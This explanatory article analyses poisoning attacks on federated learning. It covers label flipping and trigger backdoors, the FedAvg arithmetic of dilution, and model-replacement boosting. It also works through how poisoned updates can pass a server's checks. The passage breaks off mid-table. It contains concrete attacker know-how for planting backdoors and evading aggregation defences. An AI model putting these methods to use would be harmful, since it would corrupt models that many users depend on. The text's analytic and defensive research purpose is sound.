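# Visible and invisible poisoning attacks: do backdoors need crafted malicious updates?

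## What do visible and invisible poisoning mean, and visible to whom?

In a poisoning attack, an attacker corrupts a machine-learning model by tampering with the examples it learns from or with the learning procedure. Anyone who later uses the model gets the corrupted version. Early work attacked classical methods such as support vector machines. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) traces the subject from there to deep networks, large language models and federated learning, in which many participants train one shared model while keeping their data to themselves.

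One way of classifying poisoning attacks in federated learning divides them into visible and invisible. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose. It counts as visible because the attacker supposedly has to craft a malicious contribution to the shared model to plant it. Label flipping, where the attacker gives training examples the wrong labels, counts as invisible because the attacker's machine trains exactly as the protocol prescribes. Judging this classification requires knowing how contributions are sent and who can see them.

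### How federated learning combines many contributions

Google introduced federated learning in 2017, and Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, list Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and a financial risk service from WeBank among its uses. The participants, which may be phones, hospitals or banks, go by the name of clients. A server coordinates them in rounds:

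1. The server sends the current shared model to the clients.
2. Each client trains its copy of the model on its own data.
3. Each client sends back an update, meaning the change that training made to the model's parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts). The data stay where they are.
4. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and starts the next round.

The standard rule for step 4 is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Write $w_{t-1}$ for the shared model at the start of round $t$, $w_t^k$ for the copy that client $k$ has trained, $\Delta_k = w_t^k - w_{t-1}$ for that client's update, $n_k$ for the number of its training examples, and $N$ for the total across all $K$ clients. Then

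$$w_t \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,w_t^k \;=\; w_{t-1}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,\Delta_k .$$

Averaging the trained copies is the same as adding the average update to the old model, because the weights $n_k/N$ add up to one.

A tutorial written for a summer school in Paris supplies a convenient example. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, had ten clients jointly train a model to recognise small sketches in ten classes, among them circle, star, cloud and donut. Their clients held between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches each. Suppose instead that all ten hold the same number, so that every client has a weight of one tenth:

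$$w_t = w_{t-1}+\tfrac{1}{10}\,(\Delta_1+\dots+\Delta_{10}).$$

With equal weights, if nine clients' updates each raise a parameter by 0.02 and the tenth lowers it by 0.05, the shared parameter rises by (0.18 − 0.05)/10 = 0.013. The tenth update makes the increase smaller but doesn't reverse it. Some systems use equal weights on purpose because, as *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated backdoors, points out, a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by overstating the size of its dataset.

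Honest clients' updates also differ from one another, because their data differs. In the tutorial's population, sketches of the sun made up 35% of one client's data and smiley faces 39% of another's, while several clients had only twenty examples of some classes. Researchers call such uneven data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). It is normal in federated learning, so when a server checks for unusual updates, most of them will be slightly unusual.

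### Two ways to poison, and two attacks

Researchers usually classify federated poisoning attacks by where the attacker intervenes. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data or their labels and otherwise follows the training procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the local training procedure, or alters the update before sending it. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, makes the same distinction for AI systems in general, describing model poisoning as tampering with the model or its training program but not the training data.

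Suppose an attacker controls one or more of the ten sketch clients and wants the shared model to output "donut" when it should not. The tutorial contains two versions of this goal.

In the label-flipping version, the attacker relabels every circle in its own training data as a donut without changing the drawings. If the attack works, the shared model will classify ordinary circles as donuts, whoever drew them. Older examples use handwritten digits. *Threats to Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and Yang, 2020), for instance, describes clients that relabel all their 1s as 7s.

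In the backdoor version, the attacker picks a fifth of its training sketches at random from all the classes except donut and labels them as donuts. It also adds a trigger to each one by turning a fixed pattern of 32 pixels in the bottom-right corner white. If the attack works, the model still recognises ordinary circles and stars, but classifies them as donuts when they have the trigger.

Two numbers measure the outcome of an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without a trigger, that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, and what counts as an attacked input depends on the attack. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested on 5,000 sketches, 500 from each class. For label flipping, their success rate is the share of the 500 ordinary circles that the model classifies as donuts.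 For the backdoor, they stamp the trigger on the 4,500 test sketches that are not donuts and measure the share that the model classifies as donuts. With no attacker present, their model already classified three of the 500 circles (0.6%) and 0.42% of the sketches with the trigger as donuts, so an attack has an effect only if it raises the success rate above these baselines.

By definition, label flipping affects clean accuracy more directly than a backdoor does. A label flipper targets ordinary circles, which make up a tenth of the clean test sketches, so getting the model to label all of them as donuts would lower clean accuracy by close to ten points. The backdoor targets sketches with a mark that appears nowhere in the clean test, so its success rate can rise while clean accuracy hardly changes.

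### The case for calling backdoors visible

Suppose the attacker controls one client out of ten and wants the corner mark to work. Its update has to make the shared model give a few white pixels more weight than anything else in the sketch, which no honest client's data support. The nine honest updates dilute this effect in the same round, and honest training in later rounds may undo it. On this view, following the prescribed training procedure is too weak, and the attacker must craft an update, for instance by boosting it, which means multiplying it so that its effect survives the averaging. A crafted update may be many times larger than the others, or push the parameters in a direction that none of the others shares. The server receives all ten updates and can compare them.

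The label flipper's client loads circles with donut labels, trains with the prescribed optimiser, learning rate and number of passes, and sends the resulting update unaltered. The update's size is within the range that ordinary training produces. Its direction is somewhat off for circles and donuts, but so is the direction of an update from an honest client whose users draw thick, hollow circles. A server that rejected every such update would lose many honest clients along with the attacker.

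Part of this argument is well supported. Li and colleagues observe that crude model poisoning, in which the attacker reverses its update or replaces it with random numbers, produces updates so far from honest ones that a careful combining rule can identify and discard them. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) add in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that privacy constraints and uneven client data make abnormal updates harder to spot while the server combines them. This helps an attacker whose update looks as if it came from just another unusual client.

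This distinction has two weaknesses. First, an attacker who builds an update by hand can also build it to blend in. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks on overall accuracy that keep each parameter, or the distance to the honest updates, within a plausible range, and concludes that malicious updates "need not be obvious outliers". Second, Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that averaging can dilute mislabelled data until the attack achieves very little. If that happens, a label flipper's update goes unnoticed only because it has little effect. A fair comparison therefore needs a label flip that changes the shared model and a backdoor that works.

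### The same words for something else

"Visible" and "invisible" are not established names for this distinction. Surveys of federated poisoning classify attacks as data or model poisoning, and as targeted (aiming at a specific wrong answer) or untargeted (aiming at general damage). Backdoors and label flipping are not always separate categories either. *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, treats label flipping as one method of planting a backdoor, alongside methods that use a trigger. A reader who learned the terms there would find "backdoors are visible and label flipping is invisible" nearly contradictory.

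"Visible" and "invisible" have a well-established meaning in another branch of the literature, research on backdoors in image classifiers, where they describe whether a person can see the trigger in the picture. Kiribuchi and colleagues give the standard definitions, which they take from an earlier survey of backdoor learning. A visible attack uses an explicit marker, such as a white square in the corner of an image, and an invisible attack uses a perturbation too subtle to notice. *IU* (2026), which presents an invisible backdoor attack, also divides triggers into salient patches and imperceptible changes.

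*Invisible Poison*, by Ning, Li and colleagues, describes a poisoning attack that is hard for a person to see. The attack converts a trigger image into something that looks like random noise to a person but still strongly activates a neural network, then blends it in equal parts with ordinary training images. The blended images look almost unchanged and keep their correct labels. With 1% of the training data poisoned this way, the backdoor worked on more than 97% of attempts on average, as long as the attacker could feed the trigger to the model as a digital file.

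People who inspect training data can check labels as well as images, and attackers have adapted to this. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes the progression. Early attackers stamped obvious marks on images. Later ones hid the marks but still changed the labels, so an inspector could notice a picture of a dog labeled "cat". This led to attacks in which both the image and the label look right.

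An attack can be visible in one sense and invisible in the other. The corner mark on the sketches is a visible trigger in the image sense, because anyone who opens the file will see it. A federated attacker could replace it with an imperceptible pattern and then boost the update. That backdoor would be invisible in the image sense but visible in the federated sense. Ordinary label flipping has no trigger, so the image sense doesn't apply to it.

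### Why surveys rank the attacks the other way round

Two papers also directly contradict the claim that backdoors are the visible kind. Lyu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that backdoor attacks are harder to detect because the poisoned model's performance on clean inputs does not suffer. In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that backdoors are harder to detect than label flipping because the model works well under normal conditions and misbehaves only when the trigger appears.

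Khan and Abusaqer measured the difference in central training, where one party holds all the data. They trained three standard classifiers on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. Logistic regression lost 7.05 points of clean accuracy when a fifth of the digit examples were mislabelled. It lost only a quarter of a point when a fifth of them carried a small white square and the attacker's label, but it assigned 98.84% of the test images with the square to the attacker's class. Khan and Abusaqer describe label flipping as "more visible in standard evaluation metrics" and backdoors as more covert, the opposite of the federated claim.

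Their result is less general than it sounds. They gave each selected example a random wrong label, which damages every class a little, whereas the sketch attacker moves one class into another. The damage also depended on the model. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points to label flipping on either dataset. Still, the direction of the result agrees with the two surveys and nearly follows from the definitions, since an attack on ordinary inputs lowers accuracy on those inputs if it succeeds.

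### Three observers

The contradiction goes away once each side says who is looking. Lyu and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, and Khan and Abusaqer all have in mind somebody who tests the finished model. The federated claim concerns a server that examines updates during training. The image literature concerns a person who looks at the training pictures. These are three observers with different evidence, and an attack can be plain to one of them and hidden from another. (Nguyen and colleagues mix two of them. They also call the trigger small and unnoticeable, which matters to someone viewing the image and has no bearing on the model's accuracy.)

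| Observer | Who this is in federated learning | Who this is in central training | Has access to | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data inspector | Normally only the client that owns the data | The party that collects or trains on the data | Training inputs and their labels | Knowledge of which examples, if any, an attacker changed |
| Update inspector | The server | Nobody, since no client submits updates | Each client's update in every round, the shared model, the stated amount of data; under secure aggregation, only the sum of the updates | The clients' inputs and labels |
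| Model tester | The server, a client or a later user | The developer or a later user | The model's answers to inputs of the tester's choice; sometimes its parameters | The trigger, and the data behind the model |

The first row of the table explains much of the interest in federated poisoning. In central training, the party that wants an unpoisoned model can inspect the dataset. In federated learning, only the malicious client can inspect its own data. The server never receives the client's sketches, so it makes no difference to the server whether a person would notice the corner mark. The mark's appearance matters again only if a person is watching when someone gives the finished model a marked sketch.

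Secure aggregation, in the second row, is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. Clients may want it because updates leak private information. In an experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, the server used one client's update after a single training step to work out the labels of all five sketches the client had trained on. It could reconstruct the drawings only as generic examples of each class. When the server saw only the average update over five or ten clients, its estimate of how often each label occurred was worse than assuming every class was equally common.

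So an update inspector can sometimes infer a little of what a data inspector would read directly, but this would not help much against label flipping. The update reflects the labels the client trained with, so a server that recovered them from the attacker's update would get "donut". To detect the false label, the server would need to see that the drawing was a circle, and the drawing was not recovered.

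A model tester can see the circle, because the tester supplies it, but can only find failures on the kinds of input the test contains. A set of ordinary sketches includes circles, so it can expose a label flip if somebody checks circles separately or the damage is large enough to noticeably change overall accuracy. If the model labelled a fifth of the circles as donuts, overall accuracy would drop by only about two points. The same set won't include sketches with a white pattern in the corner unless the tester already suspects that pattern or has a way to search for triggers.

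### What it means to need a crafted update

In the federated claim, "visible" means visible to a server that reads updates. Specifying the observer removes that ambiguity, but the other half of the claim, that a backdoor needs a crafted malicious update, is ambiguous in a different way.

In the loosest sense, every poisoned client sends a malicious update. Lyu and colleagues argue that model poisoning includes data poisoning in federated learning, because corrupted data change the updates that reach the server. Li and colleagues even describe data poisoning, with label flipping as their main example, as a way to generate "crafted gradients" (a gradient is the direction in which training moves the parameters). If "crafted" means only this, backdoors and label flipping both need crafted updates, and the term doesn't distinguish between them.

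To keep it alive, the claim has to say something narrower, and there are two candidates.

The claim that the attacker must design something is true of backdoors, but close to trivial. The attacker has to choose a trigger, the answer it should produce, and how many examples to alter. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) says that the backdoor "requires a more sophisticated manipulation of the training data" than label flipping does. That sophistication goes into the data, and the paper classes both attacks as data poisoning. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) and *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* both plant backdoors by changing only the labels, without altering the inputs. Label flipping takes some design as well, since the attacker has to pick which labels to swap, such as circles and donuts. The two attacks differ in how much effort the design takes, and a server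 cannot see that effort.

The departure claim says that the attacker must depart from the prescribed training procedure. This one has consequences for the server, and it can be stated exactly. Let $T(w, D)$ be the model that results from running the prescribed local training on data $D$, starting from the model $w$. A client that trains as told sends

$$\Delta_k = T(w_{t-1}, D_k) - w_{t-1},$$

where $D_k$ is whatever data the client holds, false labels and corner marks included. A crafted update is one that this equation cannot produce from the client's data, apart from chance variation such as the order in which training visits the examples. Boosting is the simplest case. The client computes the right-hand side and then multiplies it by some factor greater than one.

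By this test, neither the sketch attacker's label-flipping update nor its backdoor update is crafted. In both of the tutorial's attacks, the malicious clients alter their data and then follow the protocol. *BackFed* also divides federated backdoors into data-poisoning and model-poisoning attacks, and only model-poisoning attacks manipulate the training process or the update. Clients can therefore attempt a backdoor without crafting an update. The departure claim must then be that such attempts fail, or succeed only under conditions an attacker can rarely count on, and experiments are needed to test that.

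The equation also shows why a server cannot directly check whether an update came from ordinary training on $D_k$. It would have to run that training itself, but federated learning keeps $D_k$ from the server. The server must instead rely on indirect signs, such as an update's size, its direction and its resemblance to the other nine updates. Checking these signs can miss a crafted update or flag an honest one from a client with unusual data.

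## What does label flipping do to a client's update and to the shared model?

For the last layer of a classifier, a short calculation gives the exact effect of one false label on an update's size and direction. Take the sketch attacker who relabels circles as donuts, and treat the other eight classes as a single class called "other". The earlier layers of the network turn a sketch into a list of numbers, its features $h$. The last layer multiplies the features by a matrix of weights $W$, which has one row per class, to give each class a score: $z = Wh$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

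$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}.$$

Training tries to reduce the loss $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the class on the label. The loss is large when the model gives the labelled class a low probability. In terms of the scores it is $L = -z_y + \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$, and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - e_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = (p-e)\,h^{\top},$$

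where $e$ is the label written as a vector, with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Each row of the gradient is therefore the same list of features multiplied by a single number. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a negative number raises that class's score for similar sketches and a positive number lowers it.

Suppose the model gives a circle the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for circle, donut and other. With the true label, $p - e$ is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so training raises the circle score a little. With the donut label, $p - e$ is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), so training lowers the circle score and raises the donut score. The features are the same in both cases, so the lengths of the two gradients have the same ratio as the lengths of these vectors.

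| Model's output for the circle | $p-e$ with the true label | $p-e$ with the donut label | Flipped length ÷ true length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), untrained | (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, −0.67, 0.33) | 1 |
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (−0.30, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.70, −0.80, 0.10) | 2.9 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.98, −0.99, 0.01) | 57 |

The gradient from a flipped example grows only somewhat as the model improves, from a length of 1.07 in the second row to 1.39 in the third, and it can never exceed $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the features. Most of the factor of 57 comes from the correctly labelled example, whose gradient shrinks from 0.37 to 0.02 because the model has little left to learn from it.

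Subtracting the true-label vector from the flipped one gives (1, −1, 0) in every row of the table. The false label therefore always shifts the circle and donut rows of $W$ in the same way and adds nothing to the third row. In the earlier layers, the effect is more spread out because all the classes share those layers.

### What hides the flipped labels

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, derived the same $p - e$ and measured its effect on a real update. They had one client train a network of about 11 million parameters on its share of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The client then relabelled its cat photographs as dogs and trained again from the same starting point.

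| Part of the update | Length, honest labels | Length, flipped labels | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Last layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69° |
| Cat and dog rows of the last layer | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |

A server that compared only whole updates would see almost no difference between the flipped update and the honest one, because the last layer contributes so little to the total length that even a large change there barely affects the comparison. In the two rows the calculation identifies, however, the flipped update is nearly three times as long as the honest one and has a negative cosine similarity with it. A server doesn't normally know which two rows to examine, and, as *FL-Defender* (2022) points out, the last layer also contains many rows on which the attacker and the honest clients agree.

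The attacker's own clean data can also hide the flipped examples in the last layer early in training, but not once the model has become good at the task. Suppose a client holds ten flipped circles and ninety correctly labelled sketches, all with features of the same length. If the model gives every sketch's true class a probability of 0.7, as in the second row of the first table, the flipped examples' gradients add up to a length of at most 10.7 and the clean ones to at most 33.7. When that probability reaches 0.98, the limits are 13.9 for the flipped examples and 2.2 for the clean ones.

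Honest clients can also produce long gradients, because a long gradient means that the label and the model disagree, and the model may be the one that is wrong. Suppose an honest client has a circle that the model classifies as a donut, with probabilities (0.10, 0.88, 0.02). The true label gives the gradient (−0.90, 0.88, 0.02), which is nearly as long as the gradient from a flipped label. It points the other way, but a server that checks only length cannot tell the two apart.

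*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a server can exclude honest clients when it treats disagreement with the shared model as evidence of an attack. In the simplest version of the paper's check, each client reports how often the shared model predicts its local labels correctly. Label flippers who report truthfully get low scores, but so do honest clients whose data come mostly from classes the model predicts poorly. With very uneven data and no attackers, this check excluded 18.3 of 20 honest clients on average, and the model's accuracy fell to 16.3%. The wrongful exclusions disappeared once the server compared each score with the accuracy expected from that client's mix of classes.

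Very uneven data can make a label flipper resemble one group of honest clients. Jebreel and colleagues ran a test on handwritten digits in which each client held examples of only one digit. Four of the ten clients that held 7s relabelled them as 1s. In the relevant rows, their updates were very close to those of the honest clients that held 1s, because both groups were training the model to answer "1" more often.

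### How many false labels it takes

An undetected attack still achieves little if the honest clients' correct labels outnumber the false ones. A model that fits its training labels well gives each class a probability roughly equal to that label's frequency among similar inputs. If 10% of all circles across the clients are labeled as donuts, the model should give an unmistakable circle a probability of about 0.9 for circle and 0.1 for donut, and so still classify it as a circle. The classification of unmistakable circles changes only when more than half of them carry the false label.

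Fewer flipped labels are needed to change the model's answer on a borderline sketch. Suppose a model trained on honest labels would give a thick, hollow circle a probability of 0.8 for circle and 0.2 for donut. If 40% of circles carry the donut label, the circle probability falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the donut probability rises to 0.52, so the model answers "donut". This estimate is rough because averaging separately trained copies isn't the same as training one model on all the data.

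In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) reported an early measurement of how label flipping affects the shared model. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 50 clients, and the server picked five of them at random in each of 200 rounds. The malicious clients relabelled all their dog images as cats and otherwise trained normally. The main measure was recall, the share of dog images in the test set that the final model labelled as dogs, and results were averaged over ten runs.

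| Malicious clients | Fall in dog recall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0 |
| 4% | 3.2 |
| 20% | 25.4 |
| 30% | 49.5 |
| 40% | 69.2 |

With 40% of clients malicious, the model recognised no dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. The fall was small because dogs make up a tenth of the test set, and a model that answers "cat" more often also gets more real cats right. With 10% of clients malicious, Tolpegin and colleagues found that recall rose by 3 points for cats and changed by 0.17 points for the other eight classes combined. This agrees with the last-layer calculation, in which a false label adds a push to only two rows.

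With 40% of clients malicious, the model stopped recognising dogs entirely, a larger effect than the rough guide predicts. This may be partly because dogs and cats are easy to confuse. Even without an attack, the model labelled 200 test dogs as cats. Random selection may also have helped the attacker, since with 20 malicious clients out of 50, about 31% of rounds have a malicious majority among the five selected. But similarity between classes doesn't fully explain the damage from label flipping. Without an attack, the model mistook only 16 aeroplanes for birds, yet aeroplane recall fell by 73 points when 40% of clients relabelled aeroplanes as birds.

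The damage also faded quickly. When the malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered and usually ended up about as good as an unpoisoned one. When they took part only after round 75, recall dropped sharply in rounds with many attackers and rose again once fewer were selected. The model recovers because, once it labels dogs as cats, every dog image on an honest client produces a large gradient in the opposite direction. An attacker who wants a damaged final model therefore has to keep participating until the end.

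### What happens at realistic shares of attackers

An attacker might be able to control 40% of the clients in a system with five hospitals, but this is hard to imagine in a system with a billion phones. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, note that a quarter of installations of Google's Gboard keyboard would be about 250 million devices. They argue that in such systems an attacker could poison the data of at most about 0.1% of clients. Altering the updates themselves requires breaking into the devices, so they put the limit for model poisoning at about 0.01%.

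Within these limits, label flipping intended to cause general damage had little effect, even against plain averaging. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on a dataset of shopping records. For handwritten characters, the paper is inconsistent, reporting a loss of two points in one place and about five in another. Crafted updates from a tenth as many malicious clients did more damage, lowering accuracy to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.4% on the shopping records.

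The effect is weak partly because the server selects only a few clients at a time. If it picks 50 clients per round and 0.1% of all clients are malicious, only about one round in twenty includes an attacker. The experiments favoured the label flippers by giving each malicious client 50,000 false examples on CIFAR-10, while an honest client had about 50. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that limiting how much data each client may use is an effective defence with little overhead.

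Training on more flipped examples makes a client's update longer, so label flipping doesn't always produce an update of ordinary size. One test on handwritten characters used Multi-Krum, a combining rule that keeps the updates closest to one another. The rule discarded most of the poisoned updates when the attacker used slightly more examples than the average honest client, which had about 24. When the attacker used only about ten flipped examples, most of the poisoned updates got through. A label flipper therefore has to limit its own influence to get past such a rule.

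These results concern attacks on overall accuracy, not on a single class. Later work doesn't settle what happens with such small shares of malicious clients. Rahman and colleagues studied shares of 10% to 40% in 2025. In their hardest test, 40% of the clients swapped the labels of five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and the model trained with plain averaging reached only 44.2% accuracy on moderately uneven data. Their defence excluded all the attackers and raised accuracy to 72.0%.

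A more cautious combining rule does not always help. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that when clients' data differ enough, no rule can beat plain averaging against poisoned labels by more than a constant factor. Rules that suppress unusual updates also suppress honest clients whose updates are unusual, and a label flipper's influence is limited even without such rules.

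### How close false data can come to a crafted update

A client that only flips labels can send only gradients that some labelling of its data would produce. Each example's contribution to the last layer's gradient has a maximum length, whereas a client that boosts its update can scale it up without limit. But a client that can also invent its inputs has many more gradients to choose from.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that under certain conditions such a client can do as much harm as one that sends any gradient it likes. ("Byzantine" is the usual term for participants that may behave arbitrarily.) Their theorem applies to personalised federated learning, in which each client $n$ keeps its own model $\theta_n$ and all clients share a common model $\rho$. Training minimises

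$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_n \lVert \rho - \theta_n \rVert^2 .$$

The first term measures how badly each client's model fits its own data. The second pulls each client's model toward the shared one, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

Suppose that an attacker can steer the common model to a target $\rho^*$ by sending gradients of its choice, and that these gradients settle down to a fixed value $g$. Data poisoning can achieve the same result in two steps:

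1. The attacker works out which local model would send the gradient $g$ if its client followed the rules. In this system a client sends $2\lambda(\rho - \theta)$, so the answer is $\theta = \rho^* - g/(2\lambda)$. This model usually has to overshoot the target to offset the honest clients' pull.
2. The attacker generates a large number of inputs and labels them as that model would. Training on enough of these examples as prescribed brings the client's model as close to $\theta$ as the attacker wants.

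The proof requires convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck), a constant learning rate, and a guarantee that any client with enough consistent data ends up with the model its data describe. Linear and logistic regression meet these conditions. Deep networks generally don't, although the theory does apply when only the last layer is trained and the others stay fixed. In that case, an attacker would also need to produce inputs with the features it wants, which may require a generative model.

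In one experiment, ten honest clients held 60,000 images of handwritten digits between them. The attacker wanted the model to label every digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0, and achieved this with 2,000 false examples. These were synthetic images placed close to the boundaries between classes, where labels are most informative, and some of their pixel values were impossible in a real image. A version restricted to valid pixel values also worked but needed much more data. The gradient attack behind the method failed when Farhadkhani and colleagues replaced the squared distance in the second term with the plain distance, which caps each client's influence.

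The equivalence applies to the end result of training. It doesn't cover what an attacker can do in a single round, or attackers who keep changing their gradients in response to events. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) proved in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that this freedom matters. They studied how much the trained model's loss can change when one honest training example changes. This sensitivity limits how much worse the model may do on new data than on its training data. With $f$ malicious clients out of $n$, data poisoning increases the sensitivity by an amount proportional to $f/(n-f)$. Arbitrary updates increase it in proportion to $\sqrt{f/(n-f)}$, which is larger whenever the attackers are a minority.

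The proof covers convex losses and one robust combining rule, and it establishes the gap only when at least a third of the clients are malicious. An attacker who poisons data has to choose its dataset before training begins, while one who sends arbitrary updates can watch the honest clients and react.

Ordinary label flippers have less freedom than either, since they cannot change their inputs. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, studied how much damage such an attacker can do with a limited number of flips. Their attacker handles a fraction $k$ of the training examples and may flip the labels of a fraction $b$ of those, so it can corrupt at most $k \times b$ of all labels. It sees the whole model and everyone's data, and it chooses its flips separately for each pass over the data. The server uses plain averaging.

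El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi used logistic regression, where flipping a label between 0 and 1 either adds the example's feature vector to the gradient or subtracts it. The attacker therefore ranks its examples by how far each flip would turn the gradient away from its honest direction, and flips the highest-ranked ones. They proved that this is the best choice within each pass, though not necessarily over all of training.

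On two-class problems, such as telling aeroplanes from cars, flipping 0.1% of the labels reduced accuracy by about 6%, and flipping 25% reduced the model to random guessing. With ten classes, flipping 5% reduced accuracy by 10 to 19%. For the same number of flips, the attacker did more damage when it could choose from a larger pool of examples.

These numbers look much worse than those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, but the attackers are not very comparable. A malicious phone in a federated system sees the shared model but not the other clients' data, and the server rarely selects it. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also left deep networks and robust combining rules to future work. Their result still shows that carefully chosen flips do far more damage than the earlier calculation suggests, because that calculation treats every circle as equally influential. An attacker that chooses its labels again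 every round still sends the update that the prescribed training produces from its current data, so its updates are not crafted by the departure test's standard.

### Deliberate flipping and honest mistakes

These calculations don't depend on why a label is wrong. Suppose one client relabels its circles as donuts to sabotage the model, and another client's user mislabels the same sketches in the same way after misunderstanding the instructions. Both clients hold the same dataset $D_k$ and start from the same shared model, so they send the same update, apart from differences due to the random order of training. No test of that update can therefore reveal which client is the attacker.

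A server might learn more by comparing several clients' updates. Jebreel and colleagues found that attackers' updates tended to resemble one another more than honest updates did, as expected if the attackers all make the same label swap. Honest clients can also share a mistake, for instance by using the same faulty labelling tool, so the resemblance is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove intent.

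Inspecting a client's data would not always reveal poisoning either. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that a client could poison its data, hand over the entire dataset and prove that it ran every computation correctly. A person could still recognise a mislabelled circle. But when the task is deciding which comments are abusive, the client can say that its labels are its honest opinion, and a server that discards them as outliers may be discarding the views of a minority.

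## Why would a single client need a crafted update to plant a backdoor?

The main obstacle is dilution. The sketch attacker can train its own copy of the model until that copy labels every sketch with white corner pixels as a donut. But with ten equal clients, the attacker's update moves the shared model only a tenth of the way towards that copy, and the nine honest clients' updates also move it.

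A tenth of the change can have no effect on the output, because a classifier picks the class with the highest score. Suppose the shared model gives a marked circle a score of 6 for circle and 1 for donut, and the attacker's copy raises the donut score to 11. If scores change in proportion to the parameters, which is roughly true for small changes, averaging raises the donut score only to 2. The model still classifies the image as a circle, so the attack success rate doesn't change.

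Adding more marked sketches to the client's data doesn't help much, because once the attacker's copy of the model has learned the mark, further examples barely increase the update's magnitude.

Later rounds of training can undo an attack's effect on the shared model. Honest clients' circles soon undo label flipping, but a backdoor is harder to undo because none of their sketches has the corner mark, so training on them doesn't correct it directly. That training still changes the parameters that store the backdoor, and over many rounds it can overwrite them.

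### Solving for the update

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack called model replacement that gets around dilution. The attacker chooses the model it wants everyone to have, then calculates the update that would make the average equal that model.

Let $X$ be the chosen model, which the attacker obtains by training its copy on a mixture of ordinary and backdoored examples, and let $m$ be the attacker's client. With $K$ equal clients, the FedAvg formula gives $w_t = X$ when

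$$X = w_{t-1} + \frac{1}{K}\Big(\Delta_m + \sum_{k\neq m}\Delta_k\Big),$$

and solving for the attacker's update gives

$$\Delta_m = K\,(X - w_{t-1}) - \sum_{k\neq m}\Delta_k .$$

The attacker knows the first term, because the server sent it $w_{t-1}$ and it trained $X$ itself. It cannot see the honest updates in the second term, so it leaves them out and sends $K(X - w_{t-1})$. This is the update it would have sent anyway, boosted by a factor of $K$. Putting it back into the average shows where the shared model ends up:

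$$w_t = X + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k\neq m}\Delta_k .$$

The shared model misses $X$ by the honest clients' combined contribution, so the attack relies on the honest updates nearly cancelling out. They don't cancel early in training, when every client is learning the same common patterns. Near convergence, when further training hardly changes the model's accuracy, each update mostly reflects the peculiarities of one client's data. If nine honest updates of length 1 all point the same way, the shared model misses $X$ by 0.9, but if they are all at right angles to one another, their sum has length $\sqrt{9} = 3$ and the model misses by only 0.3.

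A large miss doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor, and the two studies that introduced these attacks disagree about how much a miss matters. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, call model replacement ineffective before convergence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say it works in any round but lasts longer near convergence. They planted the same backdoor at different points in a 10,000-round training run. Backdoors planted in the very early rounds tended to disappear quickly, and those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time.

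An attacker can't choose when the server selects it, but it may not need luck to be selected at a useful time. Operators often keep training a federated model after it has converged and is in use, so there is a long period when the honest updates nearly cancel.

### Effect against visibility

Suppose ten clients train the sketch model, honest updates have length 1, and the model the attacker wants lies at a distance of 1.5 from the current one. The attacker's options look like this:

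| What the attacker sends | Length of the update | Resulting shift in the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| The update as trained | 1.5 | 0.15 |
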